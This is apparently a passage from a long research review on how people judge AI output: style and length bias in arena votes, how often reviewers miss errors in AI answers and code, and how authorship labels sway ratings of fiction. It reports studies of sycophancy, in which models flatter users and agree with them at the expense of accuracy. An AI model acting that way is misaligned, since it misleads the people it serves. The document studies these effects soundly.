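One explanation for the overall result is that better models also format more carefully and write fuller answers, so the adjustment removes some real quality. Another is that the tests measure the wrong thing, since few people ask graduate-level physics questions on a chat site. A ranking could get better at identifying good everyday answers without matching GPQA scores any more closely.

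In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), adjusting a machine judge's verdicts for length raised their rank correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. This seems to support style control, but Arena's ranking also comes from votes, so the result shows that the adjusted judge agreed better with voters, who may like long answers themselves.

### Changing the style on purpose

All of these results come from votes on answers that differed in many ways at once. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that explains its steps is longer and often better. The Bradley-Terry strengths account for a model's average quality, but not for the quality of its answer to a particular request. If a model's answers are longer when their content is better, the estimated effect of length will include some of the effect of content.

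An experiment can avoid this by deliberately changing the style. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had five models, including Llama 2 13B, write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious and uncertain, or authoritative and persuasive. Others told them to use simple words, as if for a child, or technical language, as if from an expert.

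One group of online workers marked errors in the outputs, and a separate group rated overall quality. The researchers also checked 300 outputs themselves for each type of error. The table shows the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | Online raters | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
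| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters reported three times as many errors in cautious outputs as in assertive ones, but the researchers found that the cautious outputs actually contained half as many. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. Raters had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but a confident tone seems to have made them less likely to notice errors. Complex language had little effect on how many errors they reported.

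The content was not exactly the same, because the models wrote new text for each instruction. The researchers did their own checks to correct for this, but they knew what they were testing. With only about 60 outputs per style, chance could also account for some of the gap between 12.5% and 24.6%. The conclusion would hold even if assertive and cautious outputs contained equally many errors, because raters noticed far fewer in the assertive ones.

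As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an output that the same model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these outputs as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although the mismatch did not make their claims any less true. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first, which then influences their other judgments.

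Overall scores also followed the errors more closely when the same raters had just checked for those errors. This supports the suspicion about Liu and colleagues' summaries, which raters scored on four separate scales before choosing a favourite. Asking about errors first may be an easy way to make people weigh style less.

Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, deliberately put flaws into answers and asked people and language models to compare them. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Factual errors are harder to spot than grammatical mistakes because the reader has to know the subject or look it up.

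In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants asked a commercial chatbot questions and saw its answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, and those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. The experiment measured trust rather than preference between answers, but trusting an answer because of a random citation is still a mistake.

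### Answers that agree with the reader

Unlike the effect of formatting, the effect of agreement depends on the reader's opinions. An essay against self-driving cars pleases readers who share its view and annoys those who don't, and you can't predict a reader's reaction by counting tokens or headings. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy.

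In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied models of that time and existing comparison data of the kind developers train on. They found that an answer was more likely to win a comparison if it matched the user's views, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied personal advice in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own, received either flattering or less flattering answers. Those who received flattering answers rated them higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship.

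A thumbs-up at the end of such a conversation would count as a success, and the other person in the quarrel doesn't get to rate it. But some participants may have been in the right, in which case telling them so was good advice. The ratings don't show which participants were right, because people who are wrong about a quarrel are also poorly placed to judge advice about it.

Agreeing with users can raise or lower their trust in a chatbot, depending on its tone. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) tested this with a chatbot that discussed self-driving cars. The chatbot either adapted its position to the user's or kept its own, and its manner was either warm or plain. Adapting made people trust the plain chatbot more and the warm one less, because agreement combined with friendliness seemed less authentic.

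Where people do reward it, that is a reason to have raters judge other people's requests, a question that Lambert leaves open.

### Is style a bias or part of quality?

Some of the length and formatting that style control adjusts for is useful to readers. Someone following a recipe needs numbered steps, and an answer may be long because it covers an exception that applies to the reader. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and visual pointers helped people remember and apply what they had learned. The studies tested teaching materials, not competing chatbot answers, but they measured how much people learned, which votes do not.

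Their own data also hint that voters favor formatting where it is useful. Bold text was associated with more wins for explanations (+26.7%), summaries (+34.7%) and advice (+38.9%), where it can guide the eye, but not for translations (−11.8%, within the range of chance). Code blocks helped in coding requests and hurt in writing requests. Voters who simply liked the look of formatting would presumably favor it everywhere. This evidence is weak, though, because the researchers sorted requests by keywords and didn't check the sorting. Caoui also found that voters' taste for complex language depends on the request, which is consistent with this pattern.

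In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that voters in a new kind of comparison favoured whichever answer appeared on the left. Arena added a term for this to the regression it uses to adjust for style. Unlike some differences in style, an answer's position benefits nobody, so removing its effect can only improve the ranking.

Arena added another term to correct for the advantage models had when the earlier part of the conversation came from the same company's models. LMArena's 2025 data suggested, for example, that Gemini models do better when they continue a conversation with other Gemini models. This correction is harder to justify because voters may have noticed that the conversation was more coherent, in which case the adjustment would remove a real merit.

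Length and tone can serve as evidence about things the reader hasn't checked. Suppose long answers to some kind of question are right 80% of the time and short ones 60%. A reader with no time to check is more likely to get a correct answer by picking the long one, even if the extra length isn't useful in itself. How sensible this is depends on how well the cue predicts correctness in the answers people actually see. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, more assertive answers seem to have been less accurate. A cue may also stop predicting correctness once developers train models to display it.

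Voting sites could start by randomly showing people the same content with or without formatting, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend. This would show whether formatting itself wins votes, but not whether people choose it because it helps them or because it merely looks professional. To separate those reasons, the experiment would also need measures such as how fast readers of each version find the answer, how much they understand, and how many planted errors they catch. Votes for the formatted version are legitimate if its readers also do better on these measures, and misleading if its readers miss more errors.

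Sometimes formatting will win votes without making any other difference. Researchers could then tell readers this and ask them to choose again. Readers will usually withdraw a vote for a confident answer once they learn it was wrong, but they may still like headings after learning that headings didn't help them read faster. If they do, it's hard to see why their votes shouldn't count in a ranking of what people prefer.

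Zilinskas and colleagues suggest publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side until someone runs such experiments at scale. That seems right, because different users need different adjustments. A company choosing a model to draft customer emails has good reason to use the raw ranking, since its customers will react to style too. The adjusted ranking is probably the better guide for a program that passes answers to other software, where no reader will see the bold text. Neither ranking measures how often the answers are correct.

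## How well can people tell whether an answer is correct?

Checking an answer is easier than producing one for some tasks, but people who review answers and code in experiments accept a large share of the wrong ones. This weakens a common argument for relying on human reviewers, which is that someone who couldn't write a proof or a program could still reject a bad one because checking is easier.

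### When is checking easier than producing?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives sudoku as a clear case of a task that is easier to check than to solve. A puzzle takes a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a finished grid. For other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, checking takes about as much effort as solving. Some answers are harder to check than to produce. Verifying every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

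Preparing an answer key for a maths competition, or a thorough set of tests for a program, can make answers easier to check. Cunningham (2025) points out in *LLM verification* that mathematicians already check AI-written proofs with Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. People then don't have to read the proof, but someone still has to read the theorem, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

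Tests give less certainty, since they cover only the cases somebody thought to try. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems and uses tests to decide whether an AI system's patch (a change to the code) solves each one. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for half of the problems and reran patches from the 30 best systems. About one in five patches that had passed now failed, and the top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier, lower estimates of how many passing patches are wrong, 7.8% and 12.75%. Those studies looked at other systems, and they may also have checked the patches less thoroughly.

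A long report usually comes with no tests. If it makes 60 factual claims and each takes five minutes to look up, checking them all takes five hours. A reader who finds one false claim knows the report contains an error, but can't call it error-free without checking all 60. Subtle bugs in a program are hard to rule out for the same reason, since one failing input proves the program is wrong, but approving it means vouching for every input.

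Reviewers may also not know what to look for. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* predicts that thorough research into almost any household object, such as a keyboard or a water bottle, would reveal flaws that the owner never noticed and would have paid to avoid. This is a guess, but if people can use a product every day without noticing its faults, they won't reliably find a report's faults in a few minutes of reading.

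MIT Sloan reports that companies have mostly adopted AI for tasks whose output they can check quickly, such as summarizing text and writing code. But summaries and code may only seem quick to check. For example, Liu and colleagues collected five abstracts that were well written but faulty.

Wei predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check, because developers can train systems efficiently on such tasks. If he is right, a growing share of the answers people still have to judge will be hard to check.

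### Two kinds of error

When a reviewer checks answers, the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers that the reviewer rejects. Users mostly want to know what share of the accepted answers are wrong, which depends on both rates and on how often the system is right.

Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. The table shows what happens to 2,000 answers from a system that is right 80% of the time and to 2,000 from one that is right 95% of the time.

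| | System right 80% of the time | System right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 1,440 | 1,710 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 180 | 45 |
| Right answers rejected | 160 | 190 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 220 | 55 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 11% | 2.6% |

In general, if the system is right with probability p, and the reviewer accepts a share a of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, then

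share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + pa)

The reviewer's effect is easier to see in odds. Review multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by f/a, which is 0.45/0.90, or one half. For the weaker system, the odds fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 8 (one wrong answer for every eight right ones), and for the stronger system, from 1 to 19 to 1 to 38. Since the reviewer has the same effect on both, the difference between 11% and 2.6% comes from the systems. A reviewer who accepted 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones would leave the odds unchanged.

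With the stronger system, more than three quarters of the answers the reviewer rejects are correct. The calculation assumes that the reviewer still catches 55% of the stronger system's errors, which is probably too optimistic, since a better system may stop making the obvious mistakes first.

### Factual answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that an AI's answer was correct. Each participant saw 40 exam or trivia questions, each with a model's answer and usually an explanation. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. The researchers chose questions on which the models had varying degrees of confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

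The researchers measured how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often people gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%.

The models judged their own answers more accurately than readers did. For the exam questions, the researchers used the probability that the model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Right answers received higher probabilities than wrong ones 75% to 78% of the time. The models' explanations evidently conveyed little of this information to readers.

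Readers also trusted the answers too much. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, their estimates of the probability that an answer was correct differed from the model's actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, mostly because the estimates were too high.

When participants answered the exam questions themselves after seeing the model's answer, they chose the same option 82% of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time, and the model had been right 39% of the time.

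Most participants knew little about the subjects, and the researchers told those who judged trivia answers not to look anything up. The experiment therefore shows how well people can judge an answer just by reading it, as many chatbot users do. Newer models get far more of these questions right, so their users see fewer wrong answers, but that doesn't make a wrong answer easier to recognize.

### Code

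Programmers can miss mistakes in AI-generated answers even when they can run the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) checked answers from the free, GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT to 517 programming questions and found mistakes in 52% of them. They then showed 12 programmers some of these answers next to answers written by people. The programmers failed to identify wrong ChatGPT answers 39% of the time, even though each had copied and tried out code from at least one answer. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of those preferred answers were wrong.

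*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured the productivity of 243 programmers, each working with one of seven AI assistants. Models with better scores on standard coding tests made programmers more productive, but productivity did not rise in proportion to test scores. One reason could be the time programmers spent finding and fixing faulty suggestions.

Some researchers want programmers to review short assertions instead of whole programs. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a result and raises an error if it isn't. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether programmers can tell if an assertion is correct. Their 86 participants were Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, who saw short functions, each with a description and one assertion. GPT-3.5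 and GPT-4 had written the assertions for an earlier study, and Kaufman and Murali picked one correct and one incorrect assertion for each of 26 functions.

Programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. If a system is right 80% of the time, reviewers like these would reject about a quarter of its correct assertions and reduce the share of wrong ones from 20% to about 15% among those they accept.

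One of the functions returns the elements that two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion required keeping repeats from the first list, so for the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the result had to be 1, 1 instead of 1. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognized that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one approved it. For a function that matches parentheses, 82% caught the incorrect assertion and 18% approved the correct one. Only about 14 people judged each assertion, so the exact percentages mean little, but programmers clearly didn't approve everything they saw.

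Real code review involves larger changes and people who know the project. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 patches that five AI models had written to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were with human-written patches.

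These maintainers were stricter than the tests, but many of their objections were about style or project standards. Others were about real faults, such as a patch that didn't fix the reported problem or that broke other code. METR needed the adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them years before. An expert's verdict is therefore an unreliable standard for judging correctness, although these maintainers had to work without the automatic checks they normally use.

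Researchers can also follow code after someone has accepted it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) examined changes by five AI coding agents that popular open-source projects merged between December 2024 and July 2025. Within 30 days, 4.5% of 4,505 merged changes needed a fix that the researchers could trace to the original change. In the same projects over the same period, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for AI-written changes as for human ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

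The 4.5% is surely lower than the share of merged changes with defects, because it leaves out fixes that came later or in other files, and bugs that nobody had found yet. These defects also weren't all reviewers' mistakes, since Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an estimate that 61.4% of AI agents' proposed changes have no recorded human review.

Acceptance is a poor guide to quality. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found that faster merging and higher acceptance rates for AI-written bug fixes were not consistently followed by better code.

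### Professional documents

There is much less evidence about documents that experts review at work. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote discharge notes from AI drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one invented passage, which described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five physicians deleted it, and the least experienced one left it in. One error is far too few to estimate how often doctors leave invented treatments in their notes.

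The audit also found six omissions. These may not have mattered much, because the same physicians left out those items 58% of the time when they wrote notes by hand.

*For the record*, a review of research on automated medical notes, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people corrected notes produced by speech recognition. But misheard words are probably easier to catch than an invented treatment, such as a splint, because they often make a sentence read strangely. The review also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot.

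Experts can also miss an error because they never look at the part that contains it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Some of the AI reviews reported faults in the papers' published analysis code. One scientist said that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code", and that the paper's core data were wrong if the AI was right. Another said an AI reviewer's criticism seemed correct, but couldn't be certain because they hadn't read all the code. People wrote these papers, but a reviewer who doesn't open the code will miss the same faults in an AI-written analysis.

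### Why do people miss errors?

Likely causes include persuasive explanations, confident wording, lack of time or knowledge, and the rarity of errors. The experiments above deliberately varied only the explanations and the wording, so the evidence for the other causes is weaker.

**Explanations.** Seven of the 12 programmers in the study by Kabir and colleagues blamed ChatGPT's clear and thorough explanations for their mistakes. People often don't know why they overlooked something, but Steyvers and colleagues tested the idea directly by varying the length of explanations. People trusted answers with long explanations most and answers with no explanation least, but those who read long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54%, compared with 57% for people who saw only the answer and a statement of confidence).

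Kaufman and Murali tested whether comments describing what an assertion checks help programmers judge it. Even accurate comments didn't significantly improve programmers' judgments, though the researchers had expected them to. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% when there was no comment. That difference could be due to chance, but programmers did significantly worse with incomplete comments than with accurate ones. Incomplete comments also made them more confident than they were with no comment. Perhaps some programmers compared the comment with the function's description and paid less attention to the assertion itself.

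**Stated confidence.** Steyvers and colleagues also had the models begin answers with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People's trust followed the wording closely, even though the researchers had assigned it regardless of whether the answer was right. Similarly, Hosking and colleagues found that raters reported fewer factual errors in assertive texts.

But when Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments in which the explanation's wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than with ordinary explanations. They selected these judgments afterwards, so nobody used a chatbot that worked this way. Still, the result suggests that chatbots could help readers a good deal by expressing uncertainty when their internal confidence is low.

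The programmers who caught an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, and those who accepted it spent 97. Haste may have caused some of the misses. But Kaufman and Murali also asked ten other programmers to think aloud, and those who suspected an error often went on to work out an example that would confirm it, so some of the extra time may have come after the discovery. An experiment that randomly assigned different time limits could settle whether haste causes misses. Wen and colleagues gave all their students ten minutes per program, so their study can't show what more time would have changed.

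Errors were common in these experiments. Half of Kaufman and Murali's assertions were incorrect, as were 37% to 50% of the answers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. Someone who finds only one error in fifty answers may stop looking carefully. Suppose the reviewer in the table becomes less careful with the system that is right 95% of the time, and accepts 99% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Then 4.6% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 5% if nobody reviewed them.

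Adding errors on purpose might keep reviewers alert. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a classroom system that puts small, realistic bugs into AI-written code so that students practise reviewing it. To test whether planted errors keep reviewers alert, researchers would have to compare people who see many of them with people who see few.

Half of the programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study said they had lacked the expertise to spot the mistakes, but the study found no significant link between expertise and missed errors. With only 12 participants, the researchers could easily have overlooked such a link. Programming experience didn't predict accuracy in Kaufman and Murali's larger study either, and participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it.

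Knowledge affects what people do once they doubt an answer. In the exam experiments, participants were better at recognizing which answers were probably wrong when the model's wording matched its confidence. Their own answers were no more accurate, however, because they didn't know what to put instead.

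## Do expertise and knowledge of the author change the judgment?

Researchers can test how much an author's identity matters by showing two groups the same text and telling them different things about who wrote it. They often use short fiction, where readers have no correct answer to check against and must rely on their own taste and their beliefs about the author.

### Six stories and 1,682 readers

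Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University ran such an experiment for *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026). They used three stories from literary magazines and collections and three matching stories by ChatGPT. Each of 1,682 people read one story and rated its quality and how absorbing it was. The researchers told each reader beforehand that the story was by a person or that it was by ChatGPT, sometimes falsely.

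Readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than human-written stories, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026). Readers also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written, whoever the real author was. ChatGPT's stories labeled as human-written therefore got the highest ratings.

Another 905 people read one unlabeled story of each kind and guessed which was which. The Russian news report *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (2026) gives the published accuracy as 39.93% for a group of 424 people and 51.97% for a group of 481.

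The second result is about what chance would produce, but the first is significantly worse. Readers in the first group were wrong 60% of the time, so they did notice a difference between the stories but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Perhaps they liked ChatGPT's story more and assumed that the better story must be the human one.

The study's main limit is that it used only three human and three AI stories. If average ratings vary between stories with a standard deviation of half a point, the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/3), or about 0.41 points, however many people read them. With 100 stories in each group, it would be 0.07 points. Matching the stories by theme reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because one dull human story would still be a third of the human sample.

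A study with many more stories had a different result. Appel, Malecki, Messingschlager and Winkler collected 100 stories from students and 100 from ChatGPT, and 380 people each read one without knowing who had written it. Readers found the two kinds equally novel and entertaining, but the AI stories less absorbing. ChatGPT did worse against students than against authors from literary magazines, which is odd because students should be easier to beat. The versions of ChatGPT and the instructions may have differed, but the smaller study used only six stories, so the choice of stories could also explain the gap.

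### Separating the text from the label

If everyone knows the true author, a low score for an AI story could come from the story or from the label. Researchers can separate the two by comparing three conditions:

- In the blind condition, readers see no author, so their choices show how they judge the text.
- In the true-label condition, readers see the real author of each text.
- In the swapped-label condition, the researchers present the AI text as human and the human text as AI.

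The texts are the same throughout, so any difference between the true-label and swapped-label results comes from the labels. The Villanova experiment had no blind condition for the ratings, but half the readers saw each label, so the researchers could still compare the stories fairly.

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used all three conditions with 556 people and 13 AI models. They took their texts from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. The researchers picked 30 of these versions from the English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version in the same 30 styles, such as a sonnet, a dream or Cockney dialect. Each person saw five pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched the style. The models did the same task in spring 2025.

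| What the judges saw | How often people chose GPT-4's version | How often models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| No author | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Swapped minus true | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

We can express the label effect with the Bradley-Terry model. Let t be the advantage of GPT-4's text and L the advantage of a human label over an AI label. The log-odds of choosing GPT-4's version are t − L with true labels and t + L with swapped labels. Half their difference is L, and their average is t.

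For people, L is about 0.28, slightly more than the effect of one standard deviation of extra length on Arena (0.238). If two passages were equally good, the one with the human label would win 57% of the time. For the models, L is about 0.72, and the passage with the human label would win 67% of the time. The formula's value of t for people corresponds to a 54.7% chance of choosing GPT-4's version, close to the 55.3% in the blind condition.

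The human label named Queneau and his translator, while the AI label read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so some of the effect on people may come from the prestige of a named author. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with plainer labels, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and found a similar effect, but they tested these labels only on models.

All 13 models favoured the human label, but the effect varied widely. It was smallest for Llama 4 Maverick and largest for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a second experiment, 14 models judged one another's rewrites against Queneau's, and swapping the labels raised the AI version's share by 25.8 points.

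When explaining their choices with true labels, the models described GPT-4's Cockney version as ordinary English with some slang and praised the phonetic spelling in the translation. With the labels swapped, they described the phonetic spelling as close to unreadable and GPT-4's version as more natural. The number of choices for GPT-4's version rose from 9 of 39 to 35 of 39. The explanations came after the choices and may not show how the models made them, but anyone using them as literary criticism would get different criticism of the same passage depending on its label.

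### Other label experiments

Several other experiments found a similar penalty for AI authorship. Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu showed people two versions of each story, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and sometimes swapped the labels. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* reports that readers liked a story less when they thought AI had written it, whether or not it had.

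The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes experiments in which people rated creative writing lower after learning that AI had produced all or part of it. The researchers tried to reduce this penalty but had little success. Writers who use AI for only some of their work may therefore not get full credit from readers for the rest.

It is less clear whether people take credit away from AI or give extra credit to humans. In *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, Zhang and Gosline (2023) argue that people give extra credit to humans, based on persuasive texts such as advertising. Haverals and Martin's experiment can't distinguish between the two effects, because whenever one passage in a pair had a human label, the other had an AI label. To separate the effects, researchers would need to compare each label with no label, one text at a time.

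### Lay readers and literary experts

In 2024, Porter and Machery tested lay readers on poems by ten well-known poets and on ChatGPT's imitations of them. Readers couldn't tell the two apart. In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities. The researchers told a third of them that a person had written the poems, told another third that AI had, and told the rest nothing. Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare* reports that people who believed the poems were human rated them higher than people who believed they were AI-generated. Those told nothing preferred the AI poems.

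In the later experiments at Villanova and by Haverals and Martin, ordinary readers also leaned towards the AI text and towards text labelled as human-written. Literary experts have judged differently. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) collected the results in the table from earlier studies.

| Readers | Human writers | AI writer | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | AI |
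| Lay readers of poetry | Famous poets | ChatGPT | AI |
| Writing students | Writing students | 12 models | About equal |
| Writing professors, literary agents and authors | Authors from *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | Humans |
| Editors, scholars and writing instructors | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | Humans |

The fourth row shows a 2024 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who wrote 12 one-sentence plots. Each plot had one matching story from *The New Yorker* and one from each of the three models. Three experts read each story and answered 14 yes-or-no questions about its creativity, such as whether it was original and well elaborated. The human stories passed far more of these tests. In the study with Pron, six experts ranked his film synopses above GPT-4's. They didn't know who had written which, so a label can't explain the ranking.

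The experts in both studies judged prompted models that are now several generations old. Their verdicts may not apply to newer models or to models fine-tuned (trained further) on good fiction. Fine-tuning can make a large difference. BART-large, the small model in the first row, is primitive by current standards, but once it was fine-tuned, business students rated its writing above that of average human writers.

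### Which features each group rewards

Marco and colleagues suspect that studies conflict because readers want different things from a story. They tested this on five existing datasets containing 1,471 stories and the judgments of 101 readers.

They first used software to measure 17 features of each story. Some describe the surface of the text, such as sentence length, reading difficulty and variety of vocabulary. Others describe how the story develops, such as the range of its themes, the links between neighbouring sentences and the rise and fall of emotion. They also measured how well a small language model could predict each text.

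The datasets used different scales, so the researchers added up each reader's scores for a story and rescaled the total:

preference = (score − reader's lowest score) / (reader's highest score − reader's lowest score)

Each reader's favourite story then has a value of 1, and their least favourite has 0. This removes differences in strictness between readers but also hides whether a reader thought all the stories were bad.

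The basic idea is that each reader gives every feature a weight, and that a story's appeal is the weighted sum:

appeal = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₇x₁₇

Each x is the story's value on one feature, and each w is the reader's weight for that feature. Suppose there are only two features, readability and thematic development. Story A scores 0.9 and 0.3 on them, and story B scores 0.4 and 0.8. A reader with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives A 0.72 and B 0.52. A reader with the opposite weights gives A 0.48 and B 0.68. The two readers disagree even though neither has misread anything.

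Real readers don't seem to add up features this simply, so the researchers trained a separate random forest (a large collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote) for each reader. For every pair of stories that a reader had scored differently, the forest received the differences in the 17 features and learned to predict which story the reader preferred. The researchers then calculated how much each feature contributed to the predictions and grouped readers with similar results.

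The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly lay readers, paid most attention to readability and the richness of the language, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how themes developed, rhetorical variety and changes in emotion. If AI stories do well on the features the first group valued and less well on those the second valued, the results of both sets of studies could be correct for their own readers.

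This explanation is plausible, but the data also fit another. Only 13 of the 101 readers were professional critics or writers, and all 13 judged stories by accomplished authors. The 78 lay readers judged stories by average writers. AI may have lost to *The New Yorker*'s writers and beaten average ones because the magazine's writers are better, regardless of who was reading. The stories also differed between datasets, so a feature could predict the experts' choices merely because it varied more in the stories they read.

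The strength of the human writers can't be the whole explanation, since lay readers also preferred AI writing to famous poets' work and to published short stories. To compare experts and lay readers fairly, researchers need to give both groups the same texts.

Another weakness is that the method shows how much a feature such as readability helps predict a reader's choices, but not whether the reader wants more or less of it. The software also can't measure a story's allusions to other books or the way it frames its narrative, which critics may well care about. An expert who appears to reward changes in emotion might be rewarding something else that tends to occur with them.

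The right judges for drafts of a story depend on who will read it. A panel of critics would be a poor guide for a publisher of airport thrillers, as would a large online panel for a literary magazine.

### Who can recognise AI text?

Most people do only a little better than chance at telling AI output from human work. Lancaster University's *Original editions* (2026) describes public tests in which visitors decide whether writing, speech or singing comes from a person or from AI. By July 2026 they had made 139,152 judgments, and average accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 69.8% across the tests. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read short justifications of moral and everyday choices and identified the source more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) tested 1,054 people on human-written news articles and AI versions from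 six models, and found that they could not reliably tell them apart.

Literary knowledge doesn't seem to help people much in identifying AI writing. In the Villanova study, self-described experts on AI guessed better, but self-described experts on fiction did not. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) discusses a test in which 69 professional translators read two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia. About as many translators got all three wrong as got all three right.

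Published authors can also misjudge whether a story was written by AI. Lawrence (2025), a fantasy novelist, ran an informal test on his blog with very short stories by published writers and by ChatGPT. One of the writers took the test and got four of five guesses wrong. That writer's two favourite stories were both by ChatGPT.

Experience with AI could help people recognize its writing because language models produce patterns that regular users can learn. Their stories tend to explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot. Literary experts may dislike these patterns without connecting them to AI, which would explain how they can prefer human stories in blind tests even though literary expertise doesn't help people tell whether a person or AI wrote a story.

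The evidence for this is limited because the Villanova result relies on people's own descriptions of their expertise. Few of its online participants were likely to be professional critics, so it is weak evidence of what critics can do. Subject knowledge may also matter. Loth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between accuracy and people's claimed expertise in the subject, so claimed expertise would account for about 12% of the variation in accuracy (0.35 squared).

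An average near 50% is also compatible with a few people being very good at this, but a short test won't identify them. Someone who guesses by coin toss on eight stories has about a 14% chance of getting at least six right. Among 1,000 people who are all guessing, roughly 145 would look skilled. Researchers would have to retest the high scorers on new texts to find out which of them are skilled.

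People who rely on their impressions risk falsely accusing writers of using AI. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* reports that readers claimed three of the five winning entries in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize were AI-generated. An AI-detection program supported the claim, but a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive.

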